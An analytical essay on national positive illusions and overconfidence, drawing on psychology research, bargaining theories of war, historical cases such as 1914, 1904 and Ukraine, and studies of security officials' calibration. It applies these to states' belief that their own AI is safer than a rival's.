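# National positive illusions and overconfidence in states' judgments of their own safety

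## What is a national positive illusion?

The asymmetry belief is the belief that one's own country's artificial intelligence (AI) would be benign and a rival's would be malign. If people in two rival countries hold this belief about each other, they cannot all be right, unless by "benign" they mean only "good for us".

A national positive illusion is an exaggerated belief in a country's virtue, its control over events or its future, common among its people or those who govern it. Psychologists had documented these exaggerations in individuals for decades before Dominic Johnson, in *Overconfidence and War*, used them to explain why governments fight wars they go on to lose. Such an illusion is one possible explanation of the asymmetry belief. The competing explanation is that the belief is true of one of the countries. Telling the two apart requires being clear about what overconfidence is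 and when a wrong judgment counts as bias.

### The three forms of overconfidence

Overconfidence is rating one's ability, prospects or knowledge higher than the facts warrant. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) showed that researchers had used the word for three different things. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student believes she got five quiz answers right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, as when she believes she came top of a class in which half the students beat her. Overprecision is being too sure of what one knows. Psychologists usually test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some number, such as the length of the Nile. In the older experiments the paper reviews, these ranges contained the right answer less than half the time.

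A person who shows one form of overconfidence may not show the others. Moore and Healy gave 82 participants 18 ten-question quizzes, some easy and some very hard, and paid them for accurately guessing their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the hard quizzes, where the average score was 0.71, people overestimated their own score by 0.79 points but placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to the other person. On the easy quizzes, where the average was 8.86, they underestimated their own score by 0.22 points but placed themselves 0.48 points too high. Only overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. People were 90.5% confident in ranges that contained the actual score 73.1% of the time.

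Moore and Healy's explanation of the first two patterns needs no vanity. Someone who has just finished a quiz has a rough impression of her own score and much less information about anyone else's, so she mixes that impression with what she expected beforehand:

expected score = *w* × prior expectation + (1 − *w*) × impression

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the impression gets less reliable, so it is larger for other people's scores than for her own. Suppose she expected everyone to get a 5, but the quiz was very hard and her impression is that everyone, including her, got 1. With a *w* of 0.2 for herself and 0.5 for others (weights chosen only for illustration), she guesses 1.8 for herself and 3 for them, so she overestimates her own score but still ranks herself below everyone else.

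Officials similarly know their own laboratories better than a rival's. Keeping a dangerous technology under control is plausibly hard, and probably harder than most officials expect at first. If so, the model implies that a government will overrate its own control and still suspect that the rival is managing better. By contrast, officials who hold the asymmetry belief rate their own control highly and the rival's poorly. Incomplete information alone can't produce that belief when the task is hard. Officials would have to start out expecting less of the rival than of themselves, which they might do out of prejudice or because they know the rival's record.

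### Positive illusions, and whether they are healthy

Psychologists have considerable evidence that people think well of themselves by default. In *Illusion and Well-Being*, Taylor and Brown (1988) grouped this evidence into three "positive illusions": unrealistically positive views of oneself, exaggerated perceptions of one's control, and unrealistic optimism. Most people rate their driving above average. Students who worked on a group task rated themselves as friendlier and warmer than observers rated them. People act as if they have more control over dice they throw themselves, and most think they are more likely than their peers to get a good salary and less likely to have a car accident. Taylor and Brown preferred "illusion" to "error" because they meant a lasting pattern with a direction, whereas an error could be momentary carelessness.

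In minimal group experiments, psychologists divide strangers into groups on some trivial ground, and people still rate their own group above the other. The groups have no history, so nobody can have learned anything about them that would justify the preference.

Before 1988, most psychologists treated an accurate view of oneself as part of mental health. Taylor and Brown argued that positive illusions are normal and helpful, since people who hold them tend to be happier and to persist longer at difficult work. Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental Health?*, reviewed the same evidence and concluded that the benefit "remains unproven". They also doubted that all these beliefs were illusions. Students at an elite university may be right to think themselves better than most people, and people who define a good quality differently may each rate well by their own definition.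 Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, answered that students also rank themselves above fellow students at their own university, and patients rank themselves above others with the same disease. They regarded the flattering definitions as the way people maintain an illusion. Block and Colvin replied that the two readings could not be reconciled and left readers to choose.

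The argument over definitions applies to countries almost unchanged. One country might measure the safety of its AI by how freely journalists can report an accident, another by how quickly the state can shut a system down, and each would rank first on its own measure. Whether to call that an illusion depends on whether people chose the measure because it makes their country look good.

The benefit of positive illusions for well-being is small, if it exists at all. In *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018) pooled 299 samples with 126,916 people. People who thought too well of themselves reported greater well-being, but the correlation was only .18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation between people. It fell to .12 when acquaintances or clinicians rated the well-being instead. The psychologist Schimmack objects on his blog, Replication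 Index, that most of these studies correlate one self-rating with another, so people who flatter themselves on one questionnaire will do the same on the other. He and Hyunji Kim studied 458 families, each made up of a student and both parents, and found no significant link between a person's positive illusions and their well-being, measured by what all three family members agreed on.

For judging states, how common the exaggerations are matters more than whether they make anyone happy, but there is a gap in the evidence on how common they are. Ethical Systems' *Can Geopolitical Decision-Making Benefit from a Little Bias?*, a review of a later book by Johnson, points out that much of the research he relies on studied North Americans and Western Europeans, and that overconfidence takes different forms in different cultures. A theory about both sides of a rivalry between the United States and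 China therefore needs evidence from both countries.

### Calibration

Calling a judgment too confident requires something to compare it with. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. If someone is well calibrated, about 90% of the things they call 90% likely prove true. The table gives invented results for three forecasters. Each made 100 forecasts at every level of confidence, all of the form "this will turn out well for our country", and the columns show how many did turn out well.

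| Stated chance of a good outcome | Well calibrated | Too sure | Too hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 25 | 3 |
| 30% | 30 | 40 | 15 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 70% | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| 90% | 90 | 75 | 70 |

A forecaster who is too sure makes errors in both directions, which is called overprecision. Good outcomes happen less often than she predicts when she calls them very likely, and more often than she predicts when she calls them very unlikely, so the pattern doesn't favour her country. When a forecaster is too hopeful, good outcomes happen less often than he predicts at every level of probability, which is the pattern a national positive illusion should produce. The two forecasters would be hard to tell apart from the bottom row alone.

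Forecasts can be well calibrated without being informative. Someone who forecasts a 20% chance of rain every morning, in a town where it rains one day in five, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Forecasting tournaments therefore often use the Brier score, which *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* defines as the sum of squared differences between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A forecast of 90% adds 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't, so the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

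People can learn to be well calibrated. Weather forecasters are, and so were the members of the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting competition that the US intelligence community ran. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* links differences in calibration to how often forecasters find out whether they were right, and to their incentives. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but a minister who believes that the country's most advanced AI will stay under control may make that judgment only once, about a kind of system that nobody has built before. Nobody can calibrate a single forecast, so most of the evidence on the asymmetry belief has to come from similar past judgments about wars and weapons, whose results are known.

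### Three judgments a state makes about its own safety

Those older judgments fall into three groups, and they roughly match the optimism, the control and the virtue of the psychologists' list.

Political scientists call it mutual optimism when leaders on both sides of a dispute expect their own country to do well in a war. At least one side must be wrong, and the outcome of the war will show which.

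Governments also judge whether their own dangerous technology is under control. Two rival governments can both be right about this, or both wrong, and the evidence is the public record of accidents and near-accidents. Taylor and Brown stressed that people usually exaggerate control they do have to some degree, rather than invent control they lack. Similarly, a government can have real safeguards but trust them too much.

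Finally, leaders judge that their own country threatens nobody but that its rival is a threat. Both governments can be wrong at once if each is arming only to defend itself but thinks the other is arming to attack. This is one form of the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps make another less secure and prompt it to respond in kind. The judgment about who is a threat is the hardest of these to check because the evidence of what a rival intended tends to be in the rival's archives.

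The asymmetry belief mixes control with intentions. A person may call their country's AI benign because its engineers can control it, or because its government has good intentions. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, since a government's intentions can be good or brutal whether or not anyone can control its AI.

### Who holds a state's beliefs?

States have no minds, so a national illusion must be a belief held by people within the state. According to the publisher's summary of Johnson's book, "states are no more rational than people". That is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't distinguish between leaders, officials and the public. Leaders are few, and historians know their beliefs from letters and minutes. Officials and analysts produce estimates, sometimes with probabilities attached, that researchers can score. Members of the public answer surveys. A finding about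 one of these groups doesn't automatically hold for another. Voters can have a flattering image of their country while the defence ministry makes sober estimates, and a president can ignore those estimates.

A bureaucracy is better at removing its members' random errors than a bias they share. The average of a hundred analysts' judgments will be close to the truth if each errs at random. But if they all lean towards their own country, the average will too, and their agreement will make it look more reliable than it is.

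Positive illusions may also depend on the stage of a decision. Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995) put some people in the frame of mind of weighing a choice and others in that of carrying one out. The first group thought less well of themselves and saw more risk. This finding can't be applied directly to cabinets, but it would be consistent with officials judging a weapons programme more soberly while deciding whether to start it than while running it.

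Public statements are also hard to interpret, because a government has good reasons to express confidence it doesn't feel, such as deterring an enemy or winning a budget. Taylor and Brown could cite evidence that people rate themselves as favourably in private as in public. The equivalent evidence for a government would be private records that show the same confidence as its speeches.

### Error and bias

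A confident judgment that turns out to be wrong does not by itself show that a government was biased. A perfectly calibrated forecaster will be wrong about one in ten of the predictions she makes with 90% confidence, and anyone who collects only those errors can make her look reckless. Collins remarks in *Overconfidence* that storytellers often blame a downfall on overconfidence that hardly anyone had measured beforehand.

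Bias is error in the same direction across many cases. To find it, a researcher must choose judgments without regard to how they turned out, as in the table above, and check whether the errors favour the judge's own side. A researcher can also describe the same missile test or laboratory accident to two groups, tell one that it happened at home and the other that it happened in the rival country, and compare their verdicts. A difference between the verdicts is a sign of bias, because the groups were given the same evidence and only the country's name changed.

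That experiment is hard to interpret because a country's name can itself be evidence. Someone who thinks worse of an accident in a country known for hiding accidents may be reasoning well. Running the experiment in both countries helps, because if the people of each judge their own more kindly on the same facts, they can't all be drawing the right conclusion from the names. The results still wouldn't show which group is further from the truth, or whether one is close to it. A person who would have called any rival's AI malign may happen to face a rival whose AI is malign. Evidence of bias is therefore a reason to give that person's opinion less weight, but it doesn't settle whether the AI is malign.

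## Do states overestimate their chances before wars?

Two governments seldom go to war unless each expects to gain by it, which often means that they disagree about who would win. The historian Geoffrey Blainey made this disagreement central to *The Causes of War* (1973), writing that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength" (quoted in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War*, 1995). He blamed national moods, patriotic fervour and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera later described "false optimism" as a cause of war. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) count mutual optimism among the most widely accepted explanations of war.

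War destroys things that both sides value. Even the winner would have been better off getting the same result through negotiation, and the loser would have been better off conceding it. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides missed a deal that both would have preferred, as well as what a government had to gain by fighting.

### When optimism rules out a deal

Suppose that countries A and B claim a territory worth 1 to each of them. The winner of a war would take all of it, and fighting would cause each side losses worth 0.1. A government's expected gain from war is its chance of winning minus 0.1, and it won't accept less than that in negotiations. A's government puts its chance of winning at 0.7, so it demands at least 0.6 of the territory. B's government puts its chance at 0.6, so it demands at least 0.5. The demands add up to 1.1, so no division of the territory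 satisfies both.

Now suppose they agree that A has a 0.55 chance of winning and B a 0.45 chance. A demands at least 0.45 and B at least 0.35, which leaves 0.2 to bargain over. That 0.2 is the combined cost of the war they would avoid. Fearon proved that such a range of deals always exists when the two sides agree on the odds, as long as they can divide the prize (or compensate each other for it) and their leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake. For two governments that care only about the average payoff, a deal is impossible when

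A's estimate of its own chance + B's estimate of its own chance > 1 + A's costs + B's costs

In the first case the estimates add up to 1.3, which is more than 1.2. If A had estimated 0.65 and B 0.5, at least one of them would still have been wrong, but they could have settled. Governments can therefore be somewhat too optimistic and still avoid war, and the costlier the war, the more optimism it takes to cause one. If fighting would cost each side 0.6, both governments could be certain of victory and still have a deal available, since each would demand only 0.4.

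Fey and Ramsay (2007) point out in *Mutual Optimism and War* that the two governments' estimates only have to be inconsistent, so they don't both have to think they will probably win. If A gave itself a 0.9 chance and B gave itself 0.4, they would be just as far from a deal as before, even though B expects to lose. The sum of the estimates also doesn't show which government is mistaken. In the first case, A's 0.7 might be exactly right, and only B's government might have an illusion.

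A government can also underestimate the costs of war. If A expects the war to cost it nothing, it will demand 0.1 more, just as if it had raised its estimate of its chances by 0.1. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) describes the United States as certain that it could defeat North Vietnam, but wrong about what that would cost.

### Johnson's two wars and two crises

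Johnson thinks positive illusions explain much of this optimism. In *Overconfidence and War*, he compared two confrontations that led to war, the First World War and Vietnam, with two that did not. The peaceful ones were the Munich crisis of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. He argues that leaders in the two wars overestimated themselves, underestimated their opponents and fought against unreasonable odds. In *Who dares wins*, a doctoral thesis on the same four cases, Johnson (2004) credits the two peaceful outcomes to leaders keeping their illusions in check.

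Rosabeth Moss Kanter of Harvard Business School takes from Johnson's book the lesson that conflicts need not escalate if decision-makers rely on well-vetted information and avoid wishful thinking. Another reviewer, Christopher Shea, writes that leaders might find this harder than other people do because they are unusually ambitious and few of them have recently suffered a professional setback.

Including two crises that ended peacefully is a strength of the book. Someone who studied only wars could find confident leaders in every one without learning whether leaders are just as confident when they keep the peace. But the two peaceful cases are weaker evidence than they look. A nuclear war over Cuba would have done both countries more harm than the island was worth to them. By the arithmetic above, Kennedy and Khrushchev could each have been sure of winning and still have preferred a deal,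 so the peace doesn't show that their illusions were small.

Munich has a different problem, which is that the deal didn't hold. Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands within six months, and Britain was at war with Germany within a year. Johnson returned to the crisis in a later book. According to Darwinian Business' review, *Strategic Instincts, by Dominic Johnson*, he argued there that Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, had attributed too much of Hitler's behaviour to Germany's circumstances and too little to Hitler's character. A more suspicious Britain might have stood up to Hitler earlier.

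The two readings are compatible, since a government can be realistic about its own army and naive about its opponent. But if the later reading is right, avoiding war in 1938 is hard to treat as a sign of good judgment.

### Secrets and bluffing

Fearon's paper is the main challenge to any account based on illusions. It identifies three ways two governments could reach conflicting estimates of who would win. Emotion might bias their judgment, as when leaders come to believe their own nationalist rhetoric that their soldiers are braver. The world is complicated, so analysts with the same facts might reach different conclusions about a new weapon or tactic. Or each government might know things that the other doesn't, such as the condition of its troops, its war plans or how long its people would put up with a war.

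Only the last of these is fully rational under the standard definition, because two perfectly rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. Fearon noted that Blainey's explanation, which many scholars had treated as rationalist, does not meet that definition. Moods that make nations "evade reality" are what Johnson later called illusions.

Secrets alone don't explain a war, since both governments would gain from sharing what they know, agreeing on the odds and settling. But each also has reasons to mislead the other. A government that exaggerates its strength may get a better deal, while one that reveals its war plans may lose the advantage they give it. Each knows the other has these incentives, so neither can simply take the other's word.

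Johnson and Fearon both use the July 1914 crisis as a case. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but it made little difference in Berlin. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". On 26 July that ambassador reported that Britain might join the war. The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, then worried that Britain and France might support Russia because they thought Germany was bluffing and meant to bluff in return.

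Bethmann didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he concealed how firmly it was backing Austria and avoided asking the British directly what they would do. The British foreign secretary, Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it was much harder for Austria or Germany to back down.

Johnson can read German disbelief as wishful thinking, and Fearon can read it as reasonable skepticism about statements that Russia would have made whether or not it meant them. The diplomatic record fits both readings. Fearon's examples also show that the Germans could have misjudged the situation without overrating their own army, because their mistake was about whether others would fight. Two governments can agree on who would win and still go to war because one underestimates how much the other cares about the dispute.

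He found a clearer disagreement about strength in the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. At the council that decided on war, the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty, and only if it attacked immediately. The two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to far more than 100 percent. The Tsar's government believed that Japan would have to settle for less, so it refused any real compromise over Korea and Manchuria when the two sides exchanged proposals in 1903.

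The Japanese had much better intelligence than the Russians. They knew the weaknesses of the Russian position in northeast Asia and how far a decade of reform and training had improved their own untested army. They couldn't just announce this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them.

Most European observers also expected Russia to beat Japan, and they had no obvious reason to flatter the Russian army. The British were the main exception, and as Japan's allies they knew its forces better. This suggests that ignorance misled the Russians more than national vanity did. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Russians and other Europeans may have shared a prejudice against Asian armies, and one of the historians Fearon cites describes a widespread Russian contempt for the Japanese military. Such prejudice may also have helped keep the Russians ignorant by making them less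 likely to study Japan's forces.

Fearon also argued that what he called a commitment problem can cause war even when leaders judge their strength and chances accurately. A government may refuse a deal because it can't trust the other side to keep to it later, for example when the other country is growing stronger and would soon be able to demand more.

### What an enemy's willingness to fight reveals

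Fey and Ramsay doubted that private information could lead rational governments to war through mutual optimism, even if the governments bluffed. Their argument starts with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They then say at the same time whether they want to bet that their own number is higher. If both agree, the winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, neither gains or loses anything.

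Suppose Alice rolls a 4. Judging by her own die alone, she should bet, since she beats three of Bob's possible rolls and loses to only two. Bob would reason the same way and bet on a 4, 5 or 6. But Alice can work out that if Bob is willing to bet, he has at least a 4, so her own 4 can at best tie. She should therefore bet only on a 5 or 6. Bob can work that out too, which makes a 5 a bad bet. That leaves only the 6s, and two players with 6s will tie and lose the fee, so neither of them ever bets, whatever they roll.

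Fey and Ramsay proved a general version of this for war. It holds if both governments know that war is wasteful, war happens only when both choose to stand firm, either can choose a settlement instead, and both started from the same beliefs before receiving private information. Once each government sees that the other is willing to fight, it should conclude that it has overestimated itself or underestimated its enemy.

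Fey and Ramsay's result that mutual optimism can't cause a war also holds if governments ignore bad news or fail to notice when an expected warning doesn't arrive. But mutual optimism can cause a war if a government rules out the truth altogether, or if the two governments started with different beliefs that no evidence accounts for, such as a belief that one's own soldiers are naturally braver. If Fey and Ramsay are right, two governments that are still confident when both know a war is coming probably started with something like an illusion.

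Slantchev and Tarar replied that rational optimism can cause war. In their basic model, a country satisfied with the status quo makes a single offer to a dissatisfied rival without knowing whether the rival is strong or weak. Suppose a strong rival has a 0.75 chance of winning a war, a weak one has a 0.25 chance, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A strong rival will then accept no less than 0.65 of the prize, and a weak one no less than 0.15. Offering 0.65 guarantees peace and leaves the first country with 0.35.

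Now suppose it thinks the rival is equally likely to be strong or weak. If it offers 0.15, half the time the rival accepts and it keeps 0.85. The other half of the time there is a war, from which it can expect 0.15. The average is 0.5, so the risky offer is better. It remains better as long as the chance that the rival is strong is below about 71%. In general the threshold is

(strong rival's chance − weak rival's chance) ÷ (strong rival's chance − weak rival's chance + both sides' costs)

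The government in this example isn't overconfident. If it faces many such rivals and half of them are strong, its beliefs are perfectly calibrated, yet half of its disputes still end in war. In each of those wars, the two sides' estimates of their chances add up to more than 1, because the strong rival knows that its chance is 0.75, while the government, averaging over strong and weak rivals, puts its own at 0.5.

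Fey and Ramsay had already objected that war happens in models like this one only because the rules don't let the first country make a second offer. When the strong rival rejects the first offer, the first country learns its rival's strength and would now prefer to offer more. Slantchev and Tarar gave two answers. One is that, with three possible levels of strength, a rejection shows only that the rival isn't the weakest type, so the first country may still be optimistic enough to make another offer that is too low.

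Their other answer was a version of the model in which the satisfied country can reopen talks every time its rival chooses war. War never happens in this version, but the satisfied country never concedes anything either, because it can keep what it has by talking forever. The rival would do better by fighting but can't fight without its opponent's permission. They called this result "substantively silly", which seems right, because proposing more talks doesn't usually stop a neighbour that has decided to invade.

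Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, then examined models in which either side can start a war alone. They argued that mutual optimism isn't a valid explanation for war because, across such models, either can occur without the other. This is partly a dispute about what counts as an explanation, since smoking causes lung cancer without being necessary or sufficient for it. In Slantchev and Tarar's example, a government with calibrated beliefs knowingly takes a risk that sometimes leads to war.

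In both papers, another side's confidence counts as evidence. Officials in two rival countries may each believe their own AI is safer, and each may have private grounds for that belief. If they learn that the other side is equally sure, they should trust their own ranking less, unless they have reason to think the other side's evidence is worse.

### Wargames and the record of attackers

An experimenter can record what people expect before anyone knows the result, which helps separate illusion from bluff and secrecy. In the experiments reported in *Overconfidence in wargames* (Johnson, Rose McDermott and others, 2006), overconfident players were more likely to attack their opponents without provocation, according to a later summary by Johnson and colleagues. This supports the link from confidence to aggression in individuals, but it is weaker evidence about governments, where advisers can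 object and the losses are real.

The record of attackers is more direct evidence, but harder to interpret. Johnson and colleagues cite counts of wars between states in which the side that started the war lost between a quarter and a half of the time since 1500, and more than half since 1945. These figures appear to show overconfidence, since a country that starts a war can usually choose when to fight.

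A government that attacks only when it has a 60% chance of winning will lose 40% of its wars without misjudging anything. The longer record is therefore what we would expect if attackers correctly put their chances at between 50% and 75%. The record since 1945 is harder to explain this way, though a government may rationally fight when the odds are against it. If peace would leave it with 20% of the prize, and the losses from war would equal 10% of the prize, it does better by fighting whenever its chance of winning is above 30%. The Japanese council of 1904 chose war at even odds because it thought the alternatives were worse.

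Counts of wars also leave out many of the easiest victories, because very weak countries often give in to threats without fighting. A low success rate shows overconfidence only if the attackers expected a higher one, and the counts don't include their expectations.

### A simulation in which overconfidence pays

If overconfidence leads to lost wars, one might expect overconfident states to have disappeared by now. Johnson and colleagues built a computer simulation to test this. It starts with 50 states on a grid of 30 by 30 provinces. Each state multiplies its own resources by a confidence factor when it decides whether to attack. A state with 10 units of resources and a factor of 1.5 acts as though it had 15, so it will attack a neighbour with 12 that an unbiased state would leave alone. States see their neighbours' strength accurately, and the typical state starts out unbiased.

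In each round, states collect resources from their provinces and look for the neighbour they are most likely to beat. They attack if they think their chance is better than even. True resources and some luck determine who wins, and the winner takes a province from the loser. States that overrate themselves start extra wars, always against stronger neighbours, so one would expect them to die out.

Overconfident states took over in the simulations, though extremely overconfident ones did badly. The researchers did 50 runs for every combination of several grid sizes, numbers of states and other settings. In every combination, the median confidence factor at the end was above 1, which indicates overconfidence. It averaged about 1.6.

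One reason is that many overconfident states are destroyed, but a few win several wars in a row by chance. Those few become large, and their size helps them win the next war. The researchers compare this to buying more lottery tickets. Overconfident states are also more likely to attack a weak neighbour at the same time as another state, so the victim must divide its defences.

The result depends heavily on the rule for attacking. When the researchers let states attack at worse than even odds, underconfident states did best. When they required better odds, overconfidence helped even more. This suggests that overconfidence helped because it led states to attack more often than the rule allowed. An accurate state with a bolder rule could have made the same attacks. Johnson and colleagues accept that aggression or a taste for risk might also help, but argue that overconfidence is simpler and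 still keeps a state out of fights it considers hopeless.

The advantage of overconfidence also shrinks as the losses from fighting grow, and in the basic version of the model the only loss is the province that the loser gives up. The researchers don't claim that overconfidence still benefits modern states. Their model is no reason to expect overconfident states to prosper when a mistake, such as losing control of a dangerous technology, could do far more harm than the loss of a province.

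Confidence may help in ways that the simulation leaves out. Johnson and Fowler's *The evolution of overconfidence* describes the view that exaggerated confidence raises morale and persistence, making success more likely. The biologist Robert Trivers has argued that people bluff better when they believe their own bluff. President George W. Bush's 2006 remark, "You can't fake it. You have to believe it," opens a 2012 paper by Johnson, McDermott and colleagues.

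If this is right, some apparent overconfidence is partly self-fulfilling, and a fair test would compare a leader's estimate with the country's chances given that leader's confidence. Leaders' private papers might then also record estimates that are sincere but too high.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 seems at first to be a clear case of false optimism. Russian forces advanced on Kyiv in the first days, apparently hoping that Ukrainian resistance would collapse, but had withdrawn from the area around the city by early April. The war that followed did Russia far more damage than a quick seizure of the capital would have done.

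But many Western officials and analysts had also expected Kyiv to fall within days. They had no wish to flatter the Russian army, so this expectation can't have come only from Russian national pride. As in 1904, the outsiders' error suggests poor information, in this case about how the Russian army would perform and how hard Ukrainians would fight. Russian leaders may also have had an illusion about their chances, particularly if subordinates told them what they wanted to hear. To show that they did, a historian would need to know what estimates the leaders received and whether they believed them.

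A commitment problem may also have contributed. If Russian leaders thought that Ukraine would grow stronger with Western help and that no agreement could prevent it, they had a reason to attack in 2022 even at odds they would otherwise have rejected. The failure of the first assault doesn't show how likely they thought they were to succeed.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Historians know how a war ended when they judge the confidence of the people who started it. Johnson's later book credits George Washington's extraordinary confidence with helping to win the American War of Independence, even though Britain was the clear favourite. Had Washington lost, the same letters and decisions would be used as evidence of positive illusions. Darwinian Business notes that Johnson warns against looking for psychological causes only when things go wrong.

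*War Is in the Error Term* argues that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If that is even partly true, four cases can illustrate how illusions might lead to war but can't establish how often they do.

A subtler problem with studying wars would remain even if historians had perfect records and no hindsight. Suppose that in every dispute each side has a 0.5 chance of winning. Each government estimates its own chance at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, with equal probability and independently of the other. These governments make large errors, but on average they don't favour themselves. As before, each side loses 0.1 by going to war, so they fight when their estimates add up to more than 1.2.

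| | B says 0.25 | B says 0.5 | B says 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says 0.25 | Deal | Deal | Deal |
| A says 0.5 | Deal | Deal | War |
| A says 0.75 | Deal | War | War |

Across all the disputes, governments' estimates of their own chances show no overall bias. But a third of the disputes end in war, and in those the average estimate is 0.67, although the true figure is 0.5. A historian who studied only the wars would conclude that governments are badly overconfident, because the pessimists settled and are missing from the sample.

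The governments in this example make one mistake by taking their own estimates at face value, as Alice did before she thought about Bob. They fail to learn from the other side's behaviour, and that failure would produce wars even if nobody had a flattering view of their own country.

So leaders' confidence on the eve of wars, however well documented, is weak evidence of a general bias. Better evidence would be many estimates that people wrote down before the outcome, in disputes that ended peacefully as well as in wars. Cabinets rarely record odds as exact as the Japanese chief of staff's fifty-fifty, but their officials and analysts sometimes do.

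## Are security officials less overconfident than other people?

Military officers, diplomats and intelligence analysts judge uncertain events abroad for a living, and their mistakes can get people killed. If expertise and responsibility reduced overconfidence, these officials should be less overconfident than the public. Whether they are matters for the asymmetry belief, because many of the people who voice it are officials or executives.

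*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyses 63,130 judgments by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Friedman collected them between 2015 and 2023 at the US National War College, the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. Almost three quarters of the officials were serving military officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. More than 90% of most classes took part, so the results don't come only from officials who were keen to participate.

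Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. Most of the statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. About 2,500 of the judgments were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Few officials knew whether most of the statements were true, so they had to say how sure they were. American officials faced a similar task in 2011, when they had to judge whether Osama bin Laden was living in a particular Pakistani town.

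### How often the officials were right

When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Putting the estimates into words didn't help much, since 32% of the statements that officials called "almost certain" were false. They were even more overconfident in their forecasts, though Friedman warns that the forecasting questions may have been harder.

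He compared the officials with two other groups. One was 775 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They took the same survey as one National War College class. The other group was the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project. The table shows how often statements or forecasts turned out to be true when people in each group called them 80% or 95% likely.

| Stated chance | Security officials | Online workers | Good Judgment Project |
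|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The online workers are the better comparison because they answered the same questions as some of the officials. The officials did slightly better than the workers at the top of the scale and no better at 80%. The volunteers did much better than either group, but they answered different questions in a forecasting tournament, so their results don't show that officials are worse than the public. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, Friedman has found similar overconfidence among undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals.

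Friedman found overconfidence in all nineteen classes and on almost every subset of his more than 250 questions, so a few trick questions with surprising answers can't explain the result. But the 57% figure depends on how hard the questions were, and officials might do better on subjects they work on every day.

### The price of too much certainty

The Brier score shows what this overconfidence costs. Friedman averaged the squared gaps between each estimate and the truth, so lower scores are better. Suppose someone says 90% every time and is right 60% of the time. Her score is

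0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33

Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25. If the first person had said 60% every time, she would have scored 0.24. So her knowledge improved her score by 0.01 compared with knowing nothing, but her excess certainty worsened it by 0.09.

The officials' average score was 0.280. Sixty-eight percent of them did worse than 0.25, the score they would have gotten by answering 50% to everything. About one in six did worse than 0.335, the expected score for picking probabilities at random. The officials showed some knowledge, since they generally gave higher probabilities to statements that were more likely to be true. But their estimates were too close to 0% or 100%, and 96% of them would have improved their scores by being less certain about every statement.

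Within each class, the officials who expressed the most certainty tended to be the least accurate. A minister who relies on the adviser who sounds most certain is therefore likely to be relying on one of the less accurate ones.

### A lean towards "yes"

Statements that officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, an error of 33 percentage points, while statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time, a smaller error of 22 points. Friedman describes this difference as a bias towards false positives, meaning that officials were especially prone to believe false statements.

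The pattern might have come from how he phrased the questions, so he tested this with an experiment. He asked some officials how likely it was that the terrorist group ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The two average answers should add up to 100%, or slightly less if a tie is possible. Across 280 such questions, the sum averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% for 244 of them. People may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or they may tend to agree with survey statements.

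Friedman suggests that this habit contributes to mutual optimism and to threat inflation, or rating an outside danger higher than the evidence warrants. The habit is probably too weak to cause many wars by itself. Two governments whose estimates of their own chances of winning added up to 110% could still reach a deal if each would lose a tenth of the prize's value by fighting.

The bias also leads people to favour whatever proposition they are discussing, whichever country it makes look better. Officials will probably lean towards yes when they consider whether their own safeguards will hold, and also when they consider whether those safeguards will fail. A government that asks whether its own AI safeguards will hold and whether its rival's will fail could therefore arrive at the asymmetry belief without favouring itself in its answers, though it might show favouritism in choosing those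 questions.

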